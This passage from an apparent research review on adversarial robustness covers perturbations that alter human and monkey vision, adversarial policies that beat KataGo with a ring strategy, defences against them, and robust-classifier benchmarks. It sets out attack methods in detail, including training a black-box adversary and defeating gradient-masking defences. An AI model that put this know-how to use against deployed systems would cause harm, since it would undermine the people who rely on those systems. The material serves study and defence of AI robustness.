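The two teams also disagree about why people don't respond to the faintest perturbations. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the eye may be unable to resolve them, in which case the difference between people and networks has little to do with how people understand objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail when an image's colours or an object's pose is changed in ways anyone can see. Poor eyesight may well explain the faintest cases, but not the whole difference.

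### Changes that alter what people see

Adversarially trained networks are much better for finding weaknesses in human vision. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used them to alter photographs of animals, then asked 119 people to choose among nine categories after seeing an image for 200 milliseconds. The largest changes in the main tests had an $L_2$ size of 30, which, if spread evenly, is about 20 brightness steps out of 255 for each color value in each pixel. The $L_2$ distance between two ImageNet photographs is typically about 130.

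At that size, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected by chance. Neither perturbations from a standard network nor blending in part of a photograph of the target animal had much effect. Showing the images for longer, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

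The standard and robust networks had the same architecture and differed only in whether, and how strongly, they were adversarially trained. Adversarial training therefore made the robust networks' sensitivities more like people's, much as it produced perceptually aligned gradients. This is evidence that the training objective matters.

It is less clear that the experiment exposes a human weakness. Gaziv and colleagues regard 30 as small because people tolerate random changes of that size, but networks also tolerate random changes far larger than the adversarial ones that fool them. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that an $L_2$ budget above about 20 is large enough to paste a whole object into an image. If someone pastes a crab over a dog, a viewer who answers "crab" has made no mistake. Elsayed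 and colleagues' perturbations could reach an $L_2$ size of about 49, although their viewers generally still saw the original object when they had enough time.

### Single neurons in a monkey's brain

Guo and colleagues attacked neurons directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. They fitted an adversarially trained network to predict each site's response, attacked that network, and showed the monkey the resulting images for 100 milliseconds each. They then refitted the network to the new recordings and repeated the process over six days. Their measure of sensitivity for site $i$ was

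$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2<\varepsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

where $r_i$ is the site's response and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that response across ordinary images.

The sites responded to changes with an $L_2$ size of 1, which is less than turning one black pixel white. People who tried to detect these changes were right 51% of the time, about as often as by guessing. At a size of about 2.5, altered images from a category that barely excited a site could excite it as much as images from the category that excited it most. At 10, the altered images drove the sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the categories that excited them most. Yet the altered images usually didn't look like members of those categories.

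The neural sites were about ten times less sensitive to adversarial attacks than units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. Because the attacks relied on an imperfect model of the brain, the sites' true sensitivity can only be higher than measured.

Units in adversarially trained networks already respond more steadily than neurons in the visual cortex, so copying those neurons more faithfully might not make a network more robust. This also undermines the simple explanation that brains are more robust than networks because their neurons respond more steadily. Guo and colleagues suggest that primate perception may be less robust than it seems, or that the brain corrects errors by combining the responses of many neurons or at a later stage.

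An animal's judgement may be much less sensitive to perturbations than its individual neurons are, because it can combine the responses of many neurons. If a decision depends on the average of 100 neurons and an attack shifts only one of them by a standard deviation, the average shifts by a hundredth of that amount. The experiment measured only the sensitivity of neurons, since each perturbation targeted one site and the monkey did not have to identify the pictures it looked at.

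*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) extends the comparison to human brain scans, using models that predict activity in regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Tiny perturbations moved models built on robust networks in brain-like directions, but not models built on standard networks. The effect of these perturbations on the brain itself is unknown.

### Attacks without gradients

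Nobody can compute gradients through a brain, so all these experiments use a substitute model to design the perturbations they show to people and animals. The human vulnerability they measure is therefore a lower estimate. A better model can make the attacks much more effective. In Guo and colleagues' recordings, the effect on neurons of perturbations of size 1 grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days, as the data for fitting the model grew from 20,000 samples to 100,000.

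In a fairer comparison, the attacker has no more access to the network than to the person. Veerabadran and colleagues' figures of 52% for people and 85.3% for a network meet this condition, because that network was not used to make the perturbations. Gaziv and colleagues also tested their perturbations on a separately trained robust network, and people typically needed changes about twice as large to be disrupted as much. People were more robust in both comparisons. But two networks trained on the same photographs have more in common than a network and a person do, so even this test is easier for people.

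Reznik and colleagues' experiment with pictures designed to make pairs of robust classifiers disagree shows how much direct targeting matters. Four classifiers matched people's choices only about half the time on pictures that targeted them, but 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures that targeted other pairs. Nobody has targeted an individual person in this way, so people may have idiosyncratic weaknesses too. Targeting doesn't explain the whole gap between classifiers and people, though, because the 17 classifiers that were never targeted agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, less often than people did.

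*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) is a step towards attacks on individuals. It adapts networks to a group's judgements and then to one person's, and uses the adapted networks to choose ambiguous images that might steer that person's answers. On natural images, adapting to the individual raised accuracy by only about 2%, so models of one person's vision are still crude.

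### Patterns that people cannot see

Even if people are more robust, their judgement may not be the right standard. Ilyas and colleagues found that fragile patterns predict labels on new photographs. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) connects this finding with an older problem about which regularities people should expect to continue.

Every emerald examined so far has been both green and "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green before some future time or blue after it. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but people expect emeralds to stay green. Goodman called properties that support such predictions "projectible". The definition of grue mentions a time, but someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would also need to mention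 a time to define green. Goodman concluded that the only reason to favour "green" is that people have long used the word.

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. That gives people some reason to trust the properties that seem natural to them, but it doesn't show that other properties are unreliable. Quine expected mature sciences to stop relying on this inborn sense of similarity. A network that predicts "cat" from a texture people can't see generalizes from a regularity that no person would consider. On Buckner's account, relying on such a regularity is unnatural in Quine's sense but could still be good science.

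Some such patterns may be real features of the world. Many animals, and a few people, have four kinds of colour receptor and see contrasts in a bird's plumage that are invisible to everyone else. Buckner also speculates that networks predict how proteins fold by using patterns that span the whole molecule and that people cannot grasp.

Other patterns may be artefacts, which arise from an interaction between an instrument and the world. One of Buckner's examples is the Gibbs phenomenon, in which a sum of smooth waves overshoots beside a sudden jump in the signal it approximates. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number removes it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives the wrong value there. It could help someone measure a patient's heart rate, but using its height to set a pacemaker's voltage could be a serious mistake.

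Buckner wants researchers to find out how each kind of fragile feature arises before they discard it or rely on it. One proposed test is to apply many learning methods to the same data, since a pattern that appears under all of them is less likely to be an artefact. Fragile features often appear across architectures, but in Li, Wang and colleagues' experiments they did not generally appear across training methods. Many of them therefore look more like products of the training method than properties of the objects in the images.

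### Whose concepts define an error

The opposing view starts from the classifier's purpose. Someone who searches for pictures of cats wants what people call cats, and a self-driving car has to read a stop sign the way other drivers do. Human concepts define the right answer for these tasks, so a network that departs from them has made an error even if the pattern it followed is real.

But people don't define the right answer to every question. Elsayed and colleagues use the example of prime numbers, where a model should give the true answer rather than a person's hurried guess. In Go, the rules determine who wins, so a blunder is still a blunder even if amateurs make it too. In medicine, a biopsy could confirm a tumour that a network found through a pattern no radiologist can see.

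Using human judgement as the standard also makes human robustness partly true by definition. If everyone calls an altered picture of a dog a crab, then by that standard it is a crab, and nobody has been fooled. Elsayed and colleagues recognise this difficulty and count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the original photograph. They say that experiments without a time limit would need a better source of truth than people's visual judgements.

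The correct label for a photograph or scan can be determined by the real thing it shows. Changing a scan's pixels doesn't change the patient, so if a perturbation makes a network report a tumour in a healthy patient, the network is wrong, whatever a radiologist thinks of the picture. Buckner's argument can justify using a fragile pattern on unaltered scans, but not the network's answer after someone has changed the pattern without changing the patient.

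This standard is too strict on its own, because an attacker could replace the scan with another patient's and no reader could then get it right. Testing human viewers helps, even if their concepts have no special authority. If they still identify the object after an attack, the picture contains enough information for a correct answer, and the network failed to use it. For that conclusion to hold, people need to withstand only the attack that fooled the network. This leaves open whether every classifier, including a human one, fails on some other small change that nobody has found.

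## Adversarial policies against superhuman Go programs

An attacker can defeat a Go program by playing against it, without tampering with what it sees. An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to make one opponent blunder, even if it would lose to almost anyone else. Earlier adversarial policies beat simulated robots that were worse than people at their tasks, so a lack of skill could explain those failures. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) used a strategy that loses to amateurs to beat KataGo in about 97% of games. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program, so a lack of skill can't explain its losses.

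### Capture, self-play and search

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and takes it off the board. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, so capturing it takes four moves. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, so losing a large group usually loses the game.

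Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups will survive, long before any capture. In a capturing race, two opposing groups are trapped against each other and neither is safe. The first to run out of liberties is captured, and one move can decide which group that is.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and estimates the chance of winning, along with a probability for each possible next move. Before each move, the program searches ahead by repeatedly following a line of moves that the network rates highly, evaluating a new position at the end of it, and updating its ratings of the moves that led there. Each pass is called a visit, so a program with 4,096 visits evaluates up to about 4,096 positions before it moves. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the search results and its estimates of winning match who won.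 The improved network then plays the next batch of games. KataGo's public training run, which began in November 2020, has logged more than 106 million games.

Without search, the network that Wang and colleagues attacked was about as strong as one of Europe's top 100 players. They estimate that with 4,096 visits it was much stronger than the best human players.

### Why Go should be an easy case

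In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) argue that robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in most domains. The programs' average play is far above human level, which is not true of most image classifiers. An attacker has at most 361 points to play on, whereas someone altering a photograph can adjust thousands of values at once. Go is also zero-sum, so a program trains against an opponent that is trying to beat it. Accuracy need not conflict with robustness in Go, unlike in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem, because a perfect strategy would hold up against every opponent.

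Go is a finite game with no chance and no hidden information, so a perfect strategy exists in principle. But the game has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, too many for anyone to compute that strategy, so every real program must have some weakness. The important questions are how easily an attacker can find the weakness and whether an ordinary player would share it.

Game theorists measure the size of such a weakness as exploitability. Let $W(\mu,\pi)$ be the probability that a player $\mu$ beats a program $\pi$ when they draw colours at random and the rules exclude ties. The exploitability of $\pi$ is how far its most effective opponent gets above an even score:

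$$\max_{\mu}\,W(\mu,\pi)-\tfrac12$$

Exploitability is 0 for a perfect program and 0.5 for one that some opponent always beats. Any particular opponent gives a lower bound, so an opponent that beats KataGo 97% of the time shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47. Self-play can't measure exploitability, because $W(\pi,\pi)$ is one half for every program.

Self-play resembles Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, with the opponent as the attacker, except that the opponent doesn't search for the program's worst case and uses the same network as the program. If that network wrongly rates a group as safe, the opponent tends not to attack it, and the error can go unexploited for millions of games.

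Theory gave reason to hope that self-play would make Go programs hard to exploit, because idealised forms of it provably converge to a strategy that nobody can exploit. Self-play can cycle between strategies in games like rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one other and loses to a third, but earlier research had argued that games like Go have less of this circularity at high levels of skill. Wang and colleagues tested whether KataGo's skill had made it hard to exploit.

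### The ring

Wang and colleagues' attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights or compute gradients through it. They trained a second network, the adversary, from random weights on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A random network loses nearly every game to a strong opponent and so has little to learn from. They therefore started with early, weak versions of KataGo, then moved on to later versions and let KataGo search more as the adversary improved.

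Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It did so by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and under the computer rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for territory that still has enemy stones in it, even if those stones are doomed. People usually score such positions differently, so this exploit depends largely on a scoring technicality. Wang and colleagues fixed it with a hard-coded rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and then trained a new adversary against the patched program.

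The new adversary found a much more serious weakness. It won all 1,048 test games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched program, it won 97% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million, so about 2,400 times as much search lowered its win rate by only 25 percentage points. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

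In these games, KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties one by one. KataGo fails to respond until the adversary is one move from capturing the whole ring. By then the ring often stretches across a large part of the board, and KataGo loses the game when the ring is captured.

Search offers limited protection because it depends on the same network. The network determines which lines of play the search follows and evaluates the positions at the end of them. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the search corrects the error only when it happens to read all the way to the capture, which may be many moves away.

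The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses even to amateurs. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that it exploits a special weakness in KataGo, which a win by a stronger Go program would not have shown. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. This cycle persists despite KataGo's skill, although such cycles were expected to fade as players improved.

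### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the same adversary beat two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. Those rates are low, but a player who loses to amateurs should almost never beat either program. The adversary won these games with the ring too. According to Tseng and colleagues, the attack also works on Sai and on two closed Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt. Another group used a similar method against a private copy of AlphaZero, the program whose training procedure KataGo follows, and won 65% of games when the copy searched 800 positions per move.

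Transfer between separately trained programs suggests a shared cause, as it does for image classifiers. The ring is therefore unlikely to be a local defect in one network. However, these programs share much more than self-play, and all those with published designs used convolutional networks.

Human experts also learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently without computer help. One member of the team beat Leela Zero by hand when it was playing with 100,000 visits. The ring doesn't depend on exact details the way Nakkiran's adversarial images do, since a person playing from a general idea of the strategy will never reproduce the adversary's exact moves.

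### Three attempts at a defence

Go has no natural equivalent of the perturbation budget, so Tseng and colleagues judged defences by other standards. They proposed that a robust program should not make game-losing blunders that a person would avoid, and that training an adversary to beat it should take a lot of computing power. More speculatively, they proposed that the program should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching more. They tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each defended program.

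KataGo's developers had already adopted the first defence. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written ring positions. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent, as players online found other kinds of ring. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary, but not against new ones. After Tseng and colleagues beat the December 2023 network in two ways, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, added positions from both attacks to the training set. Another adversary then beat the May 2024 network with a larger, more oblong ring.

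The second defence alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly instead of passing information between neighbouring points.

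The table gives the results of the new attacks. A network from the end of 2023 becomes stronger than the best human players at about 64 visits.

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits | Games won by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
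| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds gave the most encouraging results. Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained on, and it kept beating the older adversaries. The separately trained adversary, which had no access to the intermediate versions, used less than 5% of the defended program's training compute. It won most games at 512 visits, but its progress then stalled, and it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The original adversary had quickly got past that level of search. A second new adversary, which started from a later checkpoint of the original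 one, also failed against high levels of search.

But the adversary trained through all nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, with about a quarter of the defended program's compute. To a person, its rings differ only slightly from the earlier ones and are no harder to handle. Training against one kind of ring protected KataGo from that kind but much less from the next.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and they think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. The main obstacle is producing those attacks. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender.

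### Convolutions

Wu had suggested that a convolutional network, which focuses on nearby points, learns a local rule for judging whether a group is alive, and that this rule fails on unusual large groups. One possible rule is to add up a group's liberties by passing counts from stone to stone. If the group forms a ring, the counts could travel all the way around and include the same liberties twice, so the network would classify the ring as safe when it is about to be captured.

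The vision transformer's results suggest this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The transformer trained only on its own games, so it could not have inherited the weakness from a convolutional program. It still misjudged rings, even on boards as small as 11 by 11. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks.

The test has limits. The transformer had 16 layers and trained for 563 days of processor time, compared with more than 15,000 days for the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked. It beat professionals in two games out of three, but it needed 32,768 visits to reach the level of the best human players. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer or another design would not have the weakness.

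Some evidence suggests that architecture affects vulnerability to a degree. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On a set of 24 of the original adversary's games, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the combined one. The combined network was also better at recognising ladders, where one player chases a group in a zigzag across the board. People learn to read ladders early, but earlier programs struggled with them, so KataGo's designers added an input that marks which stones a ladder can capture.

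Nobody trained a new adversary against the combined network, so the drop from 70% to 24% may reflect the old attack's limitations more than the network's robustness. The original adversary also seemed harmless against KataGo's later networks until Tseng and colleagues retrained it.

### Too little data and too little generalisation

Wu has more recently attributed the vulnerability to the training data. Capturing races vary enormously, depending on how many liberties each group has, whether it encloses any empty points and how it connects to its neighbours. Even professionals who have studied them all their lives find some difficult. Self-play produces plenty of ordinary races, so KataGo learns to judge those fairly well. But self-play rarely produces rings, and what the network learns from ordinary races doesn't carry over to rings well enough.

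Rings vary just as much as other groups. A ring can be large or small, it can be in a capturing race with the stones inside or outside it, and the group in the middle may be alive, dead or undecided. Wu expects KataGo to misjudge many of these cases, including some that people find simple. Each adversary finds one or two of them more or less by accident, and once it is winning, its training does not push it towards others. If so, the different rings that Tseng and colleagues' adversaries discovered are examples of one broad weakness, which would explain why training on each of them helped so little with the rest.

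Two further findings fit this account. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, the official networks start to play nonsensically on boards more than about 30 lines wide, although the rules are the same at any size. Months of extra training by a volunteer produced a network that plays sensibly on such boards. The other finding concerns the flying dagger, a complicated opening that earlier programs misplayed. KataGo's developers fixed this weakness by training on hand-made positions. Tseng and colleagues' transformer, a different architecture, was trained by self-play without those positions, and it misplayed the opening too when the professional Ryan Li tried it in a game shown on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

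Ju and colleagues' experiment suggests that a network can see too few rings in training even without self-play. To save computing power, they trained their 19 by 19 networks on a million games between strong human players, where rings are presumably rare too. The convolutional network had never played against itself, but the attack still worked against it 70% of the time.

### The gift

The attack that won 91% of games at 512 visits has a different cause. KataGo needlessly plays into a position where the adversary can capture two of its stones with one. KataGo needs to capture that stone in return, but doing so would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the "superko" rule forbids to prevent endless games. The adversary has arranged the board so that, when KataGo can't recapture, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The blunder is especially odd because KataGo trained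 under superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule makes illegal.

The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so a search finds it much more easily than it finds the death of a ring, and the attack weakens as KataGo's visits increase. Wu found that the network's outputs in these positions stayed the same when he switched to a different superko rule. The choice of rule matters in almost no position that comes up in play. Very similar shapes appear fairly often in ordinary games, where the order of moves makes them harmless. Wu's best guess is that the network has learned to treat the shape as harmless and does so even in the rare case where it isn't.

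So KataGo seems to generalise too little from ordinary capturing races to rings, and to wrongly extend what it learned about the harmless shape to the dangerous one. Both exceptions are so rare in self-play that getting them wrong barely affects the average loss. The same is true of image classifiers' errors on inputs unlike photographs, which are also rare in training.

### Which diagnosis fits

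Of the possible diagnoses, an unavoidable limit is the easiest to reject here. Some exploitable weakness is inevitable in a game this large, but this one isn't, because amateurs who understand the ring can defend against it. As with human vision, the comparison is incomplete, because nobody has trained an adversary against a frozen copy of a human player. Such an adversary might well find an embarrassing weakness.

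A wrong objective and a gap in the data are harder to tell apart in self-play than in image classification. People choose the photographs in an image data set, and the training objective doesn't affect their choices. In self-play, the training data are the program's own games. A network that rates rings as safe doesn't attack them, so it plays few games in which a ring dies and gets few examples that would correct the rating. More self-play produces more games with the same gap. KataGo had trained for years before anyone noticed the problem, and its skill in ordinary games kept improving throughout.

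That fits the definition of misspecification well, since KataGo kept improving by its own measure while still making a blunder that amateurs can avoid. The misspecified part is most likely the choice of opponent. Tseng and colleagues also regard self-play as a likely cause, because a single opponent of the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration. They point to methods that train against a varied population of opponents, and to one that directly approximates an unexploitable strategy and has worked in the board game Stratego. If one of these methods produced a Go program that handled rings without having been shown any, the case against ordinary self-play would be very strong. The same test would matter for using self-play to harden language models.

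A better choice of opponent might not be enough. After nine rounds in which nearly a fifth of its games were against an opponent that specialized in rings, KataGo still failed on variants that look much the same to a person. This points towards inductive bias as the cause, and there are proofs for simpler networks that architecture can decide whether training finds a robust solution. But convolutional networks and transformers would have to share that bias. Tseng and colleagues can't rule out that deep learning in general has this weakness. Every superhuman Go program uses a deep network, so there is no other kind to compare them with.

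### Strength and exploitability in 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost his first game against KataGo badly but won the next two, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin began each game with a handicap of two extra stones, so the match doesn't clearly show that people have found KataGo's weaknesses by themselves. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* treats the result as an encouraging sign of human capabilities. 천 (2026) reports in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that the second game was the first official win by any player against KataGo, even with a handicap.

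羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) estimates that two stones are worth about 17 points, more than Shin's winning margins of 4.5 points in the second game and 11.5 in the third. The time limits also favoured Shin, who had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not use Shin's thinking time.

Shin protected a lead with sound moves, which is close to the opposite of an adversarial attack. In the second game, Shin chose the flying dagger, the opening that had caught out Tseng and colleagues' transformer, but did so to settle a large part of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes the third game as mostly a contest over territory, with no fierce fighting in the middle. The match is therefore evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength. It suggests that KataGo is roughly two stones stronger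 than the best human player under these time limits, though three games can't settle that.

Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost all three games of a 2017 match against the program AlphaGo, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid (三言财经, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). According to Ke, the player makes chaotic moves, the program follows along, and it gradually loses. He said that this exploits a bug and doesn't reflect real strength, and that it can succeed even when the program starts with nine extra stones.

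Shin needed a two-stone handicap to win by playing well, while Ke describes players who can give programs like KataGo a nine-stone handicap and still win by exploiting them. A single scale of playing strength can't account for both. But Ke is summarizing other people's discoveries, and his remarks don't establish which current programs still have the weakness. Ke also claims that the method would have beaten AlphaGo, but no one outside its developer, Google DeepMind, can check this.

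KataGo has changed a lot since Tseng and colleagues attacked it. Its developers were still working on blind spots in 2025. KataGo's first official release to support transformers came out on 29 July 2026, eight days after Shin's last game. According to the training log, the new networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. Self-play began switching to them in late August. By mid-September the developers suspected that training problems were keeping the transformers from being stronger still.

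None of this establishes that the new networks are harder to exploit. The log's ratings come from games between KataGo's own networks, and the developers warn that this may inflate them slightly. They include a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but if all the networks misjudge rings, games between them won't expose the error. Optimising a network for strength against other programs can even make it less robust. The developers list one small network, apparently tuned to beat superhuman opponents, that may be fragile and play poor moves in unfamiliar situations.

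The log contains no tests of the transformers against adversaries. These transformers have had far more training than the one Tseng and colleagues built, so they are a much better test of whether architecture and scale can remove the weakness. An attacker only needs to be able to run the network, and KataGo's networks are free to download, so the main obstacle is the compute needed to train a new adversary.

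## How robustness has scaled in image classifiers

The best image classifiers now resist small pixel changes far better than the best ones did in 2018. Nearly all the lasting progress has come from training networks on a worst-case loss. More data, larger models and newer architectures have helped mainly when combined with that loss.

### Which defences lasted

Researchers have written thousands of papers on adversarial examples, and many of the proposed defences failed soon after publication. The cause was often gradient masking, in which the gradient at an image no longer leads towards the nearest adversarial example, perhaps because the network adds randomness or because its outputs are so extreme that the gradient comes out as zero. Gradient attacks then fail even though adversarial examples still exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang,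 Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that stronger attacks have eventually broken every empirical defence except those based on adversarial training. Two approaches with mathematical guarantees have also survived: randomised smoothing, which Kaur and colleagues used, and certification, which trains a network to improve a provable lower bound on its robustness.

These failures led to standard tests. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues keep a public leaderboard, described in *RobustBench*, that is based on AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. *RobustBench* notes that in an earlier large study, AutoAttack mostly reduced defences' accuracy below the published figures, with few exceptions. The leaderboard accepts only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop when they classify an image, because defences that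 break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder. Three defences on the full list, published in 2019 or 2020, each keep less than 0.3% accuracy under attack.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness because it isn't designed against any particular defence. It measured 71.3% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained network with an added component. Attacks transferred from the original network lowered the figure to 64.2%, below the 66.6% that the original network achieves without the component. The leaderboard therefore records the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

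### A remedy inspired by the eye

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) presented a defence that seemed to match adversarial training without using it. It was inspired by the human eye's constant, tiny involuntary movements, which give the brain a stream of slightly different views, whereas a classifier usually gets one still picture. The network receives each small photograph at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes.

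Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, the earlier layers still mostly detect a dog. So they also attached a classifier to each of several layers and combined the predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which prevents one overconfident layer from deciding the result.

They reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, comparable with the leading adversarially trained networks, and about 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Light adversarial training raised the figures to 78% and 51%. The main version used no adversarial training, so it was a good test of whether a more human-like inductive bias could be enough for robustness.

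Zhang and colleagues retrained the defence with its official code and attacked it in stages. The table shows the remaining accuracy at 8/255, averaged over ten runs on 100 test images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, computed on a copy that averages the layers' votes | 32.6% | 22.2% |
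| Same, with gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with further standard improvements | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from computing the attack without CrossMax, which had been masking the gradients. None of the techniques was new, and an existing check would also have revealed the problem. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the network's last layer so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, the original evaluation found one only 60% of the time.

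The first version of the attackers' evaluation had a bug, discovered by Fort, that allowed perturbations up to ten times too large. The figures in the table come from the corrected version. These figures apply to the released code, since the larger networks behind the 72% and 78% results were not public.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesised that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. Attacks on their network often did, yet it kept only 11% accuracy under attack, so perceptually aligned gradients are not enough for robustness. This result rules out only one imitation of human vision, but it is a reason for caution about similar proposals. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports that a conventionally trained ResNet-34 becomes much more robust when its last layer classifies images by their distance to each class's centre. That comparison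 used only one of AutoAttack's attacks, so it is weak evidence until someone tests the network with adaptive attacks.

### Records from 2018 to 2026

The table shows the highest robust accuracy on Croce and colleagues' leaderboard at the end of each year, with the same network's accuracy on clean images. The ImageNet budget is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

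| Year | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | ImageNet clean | ImageNet robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% | – | – |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% | 68.5% | 38.1% |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 38.1% |
| 2022 | 92.2% | 66.6% | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 78.6% | 59.7% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the rise came from additional data. The 2019 record-holder added unlabelled photographs to the training set. In a 2020 study, a large network reached 65.9% with extra photographs and 57.1% without them, while a much smaller network with extra photographs reached 62.8%. The extra data therefore added about nine percentage points and the extra size about three. A year later, a network of the same large design reached 66.1% using 100 million computer-generated images instead of extra photographs.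 Better image generators then raised the record to about 71% in 2023. Schmidt and colleagues' theorem about robust learning would lead us to expect this need for so much data.

On ImageNet, the gains coincided with new architectures. Transformers set the record in 2022, in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, and again in 2023. But modern convolutional networks do almost as well. In one 2023 study, a large transformer reached 59.6% robust accuracy and a large convolutional network 58.5%. Training methods also improved over these years, so we can't tell from the leaderboard how much of the rise is due to architecture alone.

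Clean and robust accuracy rose together on both data sets, which would be surprising if today's networks were already at a fixed trade-off between them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with conventionally trained ones of the same or a similar design. The robust networks were still less accurate on clean images, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at this budget and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The true gap may be larger, because many of the robust networks had extra training data that the conventional ones lacked.

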